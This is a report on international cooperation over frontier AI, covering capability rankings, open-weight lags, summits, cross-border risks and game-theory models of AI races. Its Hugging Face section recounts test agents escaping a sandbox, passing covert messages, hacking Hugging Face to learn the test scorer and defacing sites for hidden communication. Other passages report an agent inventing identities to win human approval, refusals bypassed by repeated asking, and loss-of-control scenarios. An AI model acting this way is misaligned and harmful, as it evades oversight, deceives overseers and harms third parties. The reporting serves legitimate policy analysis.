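# International cooperation on powerful AI systems: shared norms, serious evaluation and the case for global coordination

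## Powerful AI systems and the countries that build and use them

International cooperation on powerful AI is the attempt by governments, and increasingly by companies, to agree on how to build, test and release the most capable AI systems. It became a regular subject of diplomacy in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first of a series of summits on it. The underlying problem is that a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the strongest systems, while people in almost every country use them. When a company in San Francisco or Beijing decides how long to test a system or whether to release it, the decision affects people whose governments had no say in it.

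### Frontier models and how people get them

This section concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Unlike a program that only reads number plates, a single frontier model can write software, draft contracts and plan laboratory work. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many tests into one score. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 141. A 2023 rule covering models at or above GPT-4's level would now cover gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download for free.

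A model's life has four stages, and a government can attach duties to any of them. The first is training, in which the developer runs vast amounts of text, code and images through the model on thousands of specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers have trained leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) in runs of more than 100 days, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, operate software and refuse harmful requests.

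The developer's own staff then use the model internally before outsiders can, partly to test it and partly for their own research and programming. This stage can last a long time, and some systems never leave it. Rules that apply only at release do not cover it. Developers who signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a joint text of governments and companies that the Government of the Netherlands posted online, promised ways of shutting a model down "including during training and internal use".

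Release is the stage that outsiders see, but models keep changing afterwards. Developers update them, and customers connect them to new tools or train them further on their own data. A year later, test results from release day may no longer describe any system in use.

How much outsiders can change a model depends on what its developer releases. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The AI Index lists 95 notable models from 2025, 45 of which were released through an API. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, though some licences forbid commercial use or set other conditions. Releasing the weights can help a developer that is short of computing capacity. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, unveiled its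 Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and three days later had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. As Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the trade-off of releasing a model's weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model privately without sending data to the developer, who cannot alter or withdraw it. Researchers can also study its internal workings. But the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model, and it permanently loses these abilities once the weights are released. The main safeguard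 left is the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests, which people with the weights can often remove. Sometimes repeating the request is enough, as when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### Who builds them, and how far behind the open ones are

Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. (These figures are from the full chapter; its web summary gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China.) Companies produced 87 of the 95 models, and universities working alone produced one. Hardware is even more concentrated. The United States has over ten times as many data centres as any other country, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

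"Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", since a model can qualify through citations or historical interest. Alibaba had 11 models on the list and Anthropic seven, but Anthropic leads the capability rankings. In the October 2026 ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The two companies held the top five places, followed by Google with 50 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. In November, Anthropic's newer model took the lead with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

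The exact order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and finance. In the October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the nine tests, which measures how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. But three American companies lead overall, and China's strength is in open weights.

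In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same overall score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, since no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are minimums, because the companies that make closed models may have had private models at the same level earlier.

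Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public contents and eight to ten on those with secret contents. Artificial Analysis saw a similar pattern in October, when it rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private tests or hidden answers. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. One likely reason is that public test questions end up in training data and raise the scores of models trained on them. The new index also contains harder tasks, so this leakage may not explain the whole change.

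For hacking, the ability that worries governments most immediately, two separate groups agree fairly well on the lag behind closed models. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models four to seven months older, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3. But models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. AISI saw some of the biggest jumps it has ever measured in two closed models of April 2026, which came out after those GLM-5.2 had matched. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, accordingly judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

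A country has perhaps three months to most of a year to prepare for what today's best closed model can do before a comparable model can be downloaded without the safeguards. This holds only as long as someone keeps publishing the weights of models near the frontier, and companies and their governments could decide to stop that.

### Norms, standards, laws and treaties

Governments have several instruments for dealing with this, which news reports often confuse. A norm is a rule of conduct that several states or companies accept, whether or not it is legally binding. A technical standard specifies in detail how to do or measure something. For a hacking test, it might fix the number of attempts per task and the amount of text a model may produce (AISI allowed five attempts and 2.5 million tokens each), because different settings would give different scores. A national law binds the people and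 companies within one state's jurisdiction, and that state's courts and regulators enforce it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but no world police force enforces it, so the parties themselves have to notice and respond to violations.

These instruments can build on each other, as when a law requires companies to test according to a standard or a norm becomes a treaty over the years. Nearly everything in the following list is a norm or a promise to talk.

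- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China sign its declaration.
- 21–22 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, leading AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris; the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the closing statement.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
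- 21 September 2026: Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission publish *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- 23 September 2026: The United Nations Security Council meets on AI.
- Late September 2026: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree to open a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- 9 November 2026: Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration.
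- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the September call, and neither signed the Paris Declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris, but Google and the Chinese developers did not. The United States and China, the two governments with the most direct power over frontier models, have dealt with each other separately. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved in Shenzhen.

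### The argument for coordination

According to the Paris Declaration, frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", and no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Many people find that sufficient. It runs together several claims, however, and any of them could be false while the others are true. Spelled out, the argument is this:

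1. Important risks and benefits of frontier AI cross borders.
2. Countries acting alone will do too little about them.
3. Workable norms, tests and checks exist, or states and companies can build them.
4. The cost of these measures to innovation is acceptable.

Therefore, countries should coordinate.

Critics dispute different premises of the argument. One can accept the first but reject the second, because a country that would itself suffer most from a faulty model has good reason to test it properly without any agreement. Someone familiar with the history of arms control may accept both but doubt that any government could tell whether a rival was complying. Two groups dispute the fourth premise: people who expect testing rules to slow down useful technology, and people who want frontier development to stop and think lost innovation is the wrong thing to count. Much also depends on what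 "coordinate" means, since it covers both two governments exchanging accident reports and a hundred submitting to international inspections. The case for inspections relies far more heavily on premises three and four than the case for exchanging accident reports.

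## How the risks and benefits of AI cross borders

An externality is an effect of a decision, good or bad, on people who had no part in making it. A textbook example is a factory that saves money by dumping waste into a river, leaving towns downstream to pay for cleaner water. If the factory and the towns share a government, that government can tax or ban the dumping. If the river crosses a border, the downstream government has no authority over the factory and has to bargain, pay, threaten or accept the pollution. The first premise of the argument for coordination is that frontier AI has important cross-border externalities, both good and bad.

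Lists of AI's dangers tend to mix three situations. A spillover is a harm that begins in one country and lands in another, as when a gang abroad locks a hospital's computers. A common problem turns up in every country, but each can solve it at home. Road deaths are an example, since a seat-belt law in Sweden works whether or not Norway has one. A global catastrophe would strike everyone at once, wherever it began. If every other government did nothing, a country could still protect its residents from a common problem with a good law, but it could protect them only partly from a spillover and hardly at all from a global catastrophe that started somewhere else.

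### The channels

The simplest channel is remote access, where a user in one country sends requests to a model running in another. Governments have a good deal of power here because the developer wants their citizens as customers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain a model for testing, order changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can also ask for source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Within weeks the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety,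 transparency measures*.

A country with few paying customers has less leverage over a developer, because the developer can stop serving it. And no country's market rules cover what people elsewhere do with the same model. A fraudster in a third country can use an American model to write to pensioners in Estonia in fluent Estonian. Estonia can ask the police in the fraudster's country for help, but only the developer can close the fraudster's account, perhaps on the orders of its own government.

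Downloaded weights are harder to control. The developer's home government can forbid their publication, but once they are published no government can recall the copies, and a ban on using them would restrain a law-abiding hospital far more than a gang. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking within months, and prices also fall quickly. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A dangerous ability that can be downloaded therefore soon becomes affordable to many more people.

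Running an open model at scale takes chips as well as the model's weights. A gang with one copy on a rented machine can't do what hundreds of copies can do together. So even when governments have no control over the weights, they have some control over large-scale misuse through the companies that rent out computing power.

Cyberattacks crossed borders long before AI. Countries run much the same operating systems and databases, so a single flaw exposes machines everywhere. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, a self-spreading program that locked files and demanded payment, hit computers in about 150 countries, including those of British hospitals. Microsoft had published a repair two months earlier, and a government that had made its hospitals install it would have avoided much of the damage without help from abroad. AI lets attackers and defenders find flaws faster, which leaves less time to install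 repairs. A national law can require updates and backups and punish attackers at home, but it can do little about an attacker in a country that won't extradite.

Germs used as biological weapons can spread across borders. The worry is that an AI model could give a person with little training practical advice that usually takes years in a laboratory to learn. That person would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and researchers disagree about how much the advice would add. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help.

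How far the harm would spread depends mostly on the germ. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, all in the United States. A contagious disease can spread much further. Ten weeks after China first reported the illness now called COVID-19 to the World Health Organization, 114 countries had cases. A government can license its laboratories, require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers, and stockpile vaccines. These measures don't prevent an outbreak from starting abroad, although the stockpile may limit the deaths.

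The last channel is loss of control, in which an AI system does something its operators never intended and they can't readily stop it. In mild cases, the operators regain control within hours or days. In the extreme case that some researchers fear, a system would copy itself to machines in many countries and resist every attempt to shut it down. Nothing like that has happened, and its likelihood is disputed. The country where a developer trains and tests its models can require the developer to isolate and monitor them, but other countries can only defend their own networks and try to persuade that country to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, while every company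 and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A mild case of lost control took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. The models ran as agents, carrying out tasks step by step with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and the test environment was supposed to have no open internet connection. Some of the agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers around the world.

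The best count of the agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

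Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). But the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

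OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement that the agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read what was in the other two. One of the services was the cloud company Modal, where a customer had left a program exposed. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal are all American companies, although Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris. It is still unclear whether the damage extended to Europe. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission wanted to know whether anyone based in the EU had been hit by the summer's break-ins, including one in which an Anthropic model attacked three organisations.

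The confirmed damage from this accident was largely in the United States, but the victim's location was a matter of chance. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they guessed that it held material about their test, and they would have had the same reason if its offices and servers had all been in France. The company also supplies developers in many countries, so if the agents had altered a popular model, the harm could have spread to all of them.

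Private organisations did most of the investigating. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement agencies, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the agents' later compromise of its own systems, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR thought OpenAI had removed nothing important without an explanation in the text. The reviewers had more access than outsiders usually get, but it depended on OpenAI's invitation, and no foreign government took part.

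Another government could have done very little before the attack. OpenAI had warnings. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the test environment on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. After a related failure in early July, the company made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. A foreign regulator would have known none of this. During the attack, a government with a victim on its territory could have helped to block the traffic and warn others, but it wouldn't have known whom to call. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) says that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI hadn't noticed until after the FBI had been told.

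Afterwards the EU could do more, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their products there. Officials told Foo (2026) that both companies had informed the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, though OpenAI can have given only about a day's notice. In October the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent both companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

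It is uncertain whether the European Commission can punish the labs, because the agents escaped during internal tests and the AI Act exempts research. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the law covers escaped models. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. If the lawyers are right, even the strongest foreign regulator has no authority over internal testing.

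A less dramatic episode shows the spillover more clearly. OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and turned it into a message board, according to researchers who shared their findings with Reuters. Helmut Leitner, who lives in Austria and hosts the site, told Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that OpenAI hadn't been in touch and that the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Researchers also found traces of the agents on a link-shortening service at the University of Toronto and on the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. The reporters couldn't verify every claim and judged the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking.

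Little money was at stake, but an American company's decision had taken up the time of people abroad who had no say in it. OpenAI said the episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face, but it did send the Commission an incident report, as Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* recorded. Austrian law might give the operator a claim for damages, but it couldn't have kept the agents away.

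Governments can cause such accidents too. Britain's AISI gave American models internet access while testing them on a fictional hacking exercise, and the agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* describes the worst case, in which an Anthropic agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to get a human to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm. Because AISI had allowed the internet access, Britain could prevent a repetition by changing its own testing rules.

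### How the benefits travel

Published knowledge spreads across borders with little help. In 2022 Google DeepMind gave free access to its AlphaFold system's predictions of the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and a biologist in Nairobi can use them without depriving one in London. Turning those predictions into treatment is much more expensive, because a medicine designed with their help still needs clinical trials, a factory, a regulator's approval and someone to administer it. Countries short of money and medical staff will get the medicine late, even though the predictions were free.

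Software fixes also cross borders. After its agents exploited flaws in Artifactory, a widely used program for storing software components, OpenAI reported the flaws to the program's maker, JFrog. JFrog's fixes protect anyone who installs them, including users in countries with no AI industry. Users who delay may end up worse off, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaws. A poor country with few system administrators therefore benefits less from the same free fixes, and help with installing them might do more good there than access to another model.

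Falling prices let more people afford older AI capabilities each year. Open-weight models widen access further because users pay no fee to the developer, and the developer cannot refuse them access. But running these models requires computers, and data centres are so concentrated in the United States that much of the world will have to rent computing power from foreign providers, who can raise the price or withdraw the service.

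The need for permission often limits access to the most capable models. While Hugging Face was under attack, it tried to analyse the intruders' activity with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders only afterwards. An American company was able to defend itself against American agents with a Chinese model because it didn't need anyone's approval to use it.

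Anthropic at first limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected technology and security companies, and the UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe able to test it, The Decoder reported. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic had reason to be cautious about access, because a model that finds flaws for a power company will also find them for an attacker, and each additional body with access is another place from which the model could leak. But European hospitals and banks were at risk from any flaws the model could find in their systems, and their governments had no say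 in who got access first.

Several proposals aim to spread the benefits more evenly. The signatories of the September 2026 leaders' call, which the President of the Republic of Finland posted, wanted stronger oversight without a wider gap between countries in access to AI. They asked for scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region but attached no budget. In 2024 the United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to which governments and companies would contribute money, computing power and models for countries that lack them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. The promise is easy to sign because it costs a company nothing today. But it helps nobody until the profits arrive, and by then the company may be powerful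 enough to ignore it.

A different approach is to share AI with countries in return for their accepting safety rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that give up nuclear weapons are entitled to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could likewise offer computing power or early access to models to countries that adopt its safety rules, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. The main objection is that recipients may turn peaceful technology to harmful uses. In 1974 India, which never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Similarly, a model that can repair a bank's software could also help someone attack it, and a government that receives a model for its hospitals may use it to watch its opponents.

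Taxpayers in rich countries may ask why they should subsidise AI for other countries when its price is falling so fast anyway. Some people in the receiving countries would rather have help building their own data centres and training their own engineers than depend on a supplier that could cut them off. Sharing results instead of the systems that produced them would remove much of the security objection, because a repair, a vaccine design or a test for a disease gives an attacker little help. A fund limited to such results would leave recipients dependent on others for the next discovery, but it could start without any agreement on who may have the strongest models.

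### If most harms are local

Sceptics can accept the argument so far and still object that it covers only a small part of what people worry about. Most of the harms that AI does to ordinary people arise in many countries, but each country can deal with them on its own. A school authority can decide whether pupils may write essays with a chatbot, and its rule works just as well if the neighbouring country decides otherwise. Countries also want different things from schools, employers and the press, so a global rule would force one answer on places with good reasons to differ. If countries set their own policies, they can also avoid copying those that fail elsewhere.

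AI can eliminate jobs across borders, but a country could respond to those losses without international rules for how companies test their models. When a bank in New York replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, people in the Philippines lose work through a decision they had no part in. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches people through prices and demand. They don't usually treat it as a reason to intervene, because the bank or its customers gain from the lower cost, and new machines and trade routes have long had similar effects. The loss is still real, and the Philippine government may need a great deal of money for retraining and unemployment pay, but it could raise that money through taxes or ask for aid.

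AI's effects on elections are partly domestic and partly cross-border. Most political advertising comes from a country's own parties, which its election law already governs, and that law can require them to label AI-generated videos. A foreign government that floods another country's social media with fake supporters causes a cross-border spillover. The target country can make platforms remove the accounts but usually can't arrest the people behind them. That justifies cooperation against foreign interference, whether or not it involves AI.

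The objection therefore removes schools, most of the labour market and most election rules from the case for binding international agreements. Governments may still want to share what they learn about these areas, as they do with road safety. The case still covers a few dangers that a country can't keep out through careful domestic policy: attacks on shared software, the publication of model weights with dangerous abilities, help with creating contagious diseases, and agents that escape from a test in another country. How much these dangers matter depends largely on how likely one thinks a man-made epidemic or a lasting loss of control is. Someone who considers the chance of both negligible is left mainly with cybercrime, on which many countries already cooperate under the Budapest Convention of 2001, and might reasonably want to strengthen that treaty before negotiating a new one.

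## Why countries acting alone may do too little

A country that would suffer most from its own faulty model already has good reason to test it, so a danger that crosses borders doesn't by itself make an agreement necessary. The second premise of the argument for coordination is that this self-interest isn't enough. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when that is true, though the answer depends heavily on the numbers used.

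### Two countries and two games

Suppose two countries are both close to building a very powerful AI system, and each must either test its system carefully or rush. Finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of finishing first, but a country that rushes while the other tests has a 75% chance. If either rushes, both can expect some damage from accidents and misuse. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025).

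If both countries are careful, each expects the average of 10 and 2, which is 6. Before any damage, a country that rushes alone expects 8 and its careful rival expects 4. Subtracting damage of 1 or 3 gives these results:

| What the countries do | If rushing causes damage of 1 | If rushing causes damage of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test carefully | 6 each | 6 each |
| One rushes, one tests | 7 for the rusher, 3 for the other | 5 for the rusher, 1 for the other |
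| Both rush | 5 each | 3 each |

When the damage is 1, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a rushing one. Both countries therefore rush and get 5, although both would have got 6 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country ignores the harm it does to the other. By rushing against a careful rival, it gains 1 but lowers the rival's payoff by 3. Countries outside the race may also suffer damage, though they have no chance of winning the prize.

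When the damage is 3, a country does better by being cautious if the other is cautious, getting 6 instead of 5. If the other country rushes, rushing is still better. Both countries being cautious is now a stable outcome, but so is both rushing. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the damage rises above 2. Rushing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of finishing first by 25 percentage points, and finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, so the expected gain from rushing is 2. More generally, let A and B be the values of finishing first and second, x the chance that a careful country beats a rushing one, and c the damage. The game is a stag hunt when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), and a prisoner's dilemma when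 c is smaller.

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. If the penalty for rushing were more than 1, a country would do best to be cautious when its rival was cautious, and if it were more than 2, caution would be best whatever the rival did. A government can impose such a penalty on companies at home, but no one can reliably impose it on a great power. Barrett (1999), an economist who studies treaties, thought that without a central authority, countries that play a prisoner's dilemma only once could not achieve the common good.

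In the stag hunt, countries need reassurance more than punishment. With the numbers above, a country should be careful if it puts the chance that its rival will be careful above 2 divided by the damage. This threshold falls from two-thirds when the damage is 3 to one-third when it is 6, so each side needs less trust when the disaster would be worse. Barrett's later work on environmental treaties, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016), is consistent with this, since he concluded that states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

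Governments also make these choices repeatedly, so a country that rushes this year may face retaliation next year. Abraham and colleagues model this as a repeated game and show that the threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the final round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If the end is uncertain, restraint can last, provided steady development leaves countries better off in the meantime than a mutual rush would. But in their model the game ends when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human mental work. The closer AGI seems, the less the threat of later retaliation deters countries from rushing.

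### Racing to the precipice

In the RAND model a country either rushes or doesn't, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ (mu), and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can win by giving up safety when μ is small, whereas capability decides the race when μ is large.

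A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of n teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a tiny risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s equals μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, again up to 1, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by cutting safety to overtake it.

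The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity towards each other and when skill matters more. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

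Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A leader that knows a rival is close behind also knows that being very cautious could lose it the lead, and a team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks. Letting teams learn about one another as well as about themselves raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the last.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that only one team wins, that only the winner's safety matters, and that any caution slows a team down. They also depend on teams being unable to make agreements or react to one another over time, and on no team thinking a disaster is worse than a rival's victory.

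Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the last of these. In their model, two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of it. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and both have a good idea of what it takes to win. By the paper's formulas, both race if they think a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If they think it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. In between, they face a stag hunt.

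The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of experts. If the risk were 5%, the first threshold would rise to about 2.9. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can put other numbers into the formulas.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the same point more simply. If the rival has stopped, building alone is a gamble between victory and ruin. For someone who thinks ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of ruin is enough to make the gamble a bad one, and for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough.

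### When rivals can see and respond

Even if knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, that isn't a reason for governments to keep their progress secret once rivals can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and when the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping capability level with safety knowledge.

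Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that a firm moving at top speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and cuts its rival's by 10%. If both firms race at top speed instead of pacing themselves to match safety, each firm's yearly profit growth is 5 percentage points higher. If racing brings a yearly risk of disaster below about 5%, pacing can't last, because either firm would gain by speeding up. If the risk is above about 10%, mutual racing can't last, because a firm would gain by slowing down even while its rival raced. Between those levels, either pattern can last, much as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing works.

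In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects that if it races, the other will too. This works only if each firm quickly notices when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before release, during which a firm uses a new model internally and its rival can't see it. A long delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival responds, and pacing breaks down once the delay passes a certain length.

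Governments that only publish their progress may make a race worse, because all a rival can do with the information is recalculate how much safety to give up. Combining disclosure with an agreement may end the race, since each country can then use the information to check the other's promises and respond to breaches. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profit, though they think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

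### Which tasks need everyone

Much AI safety work is a global public good rather than a race. A global public good benefits people everywhere, whether or not they helped pay for it. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorts such goods by whether their supply depends on the single best effort, the weakest participant's effort or everyone's combined effort.

Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, since one country with a good enough rocket can save everybody. In AI, a published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its testers would be similar, as would a repair for a flaw in widely used software. The second premise is weak here, because a rich country may well benefit enough from such work to pay for it alone. The premise still holds to some extent, because each government would rather let another pay, and a company may keep a good method secret to stay ahead.

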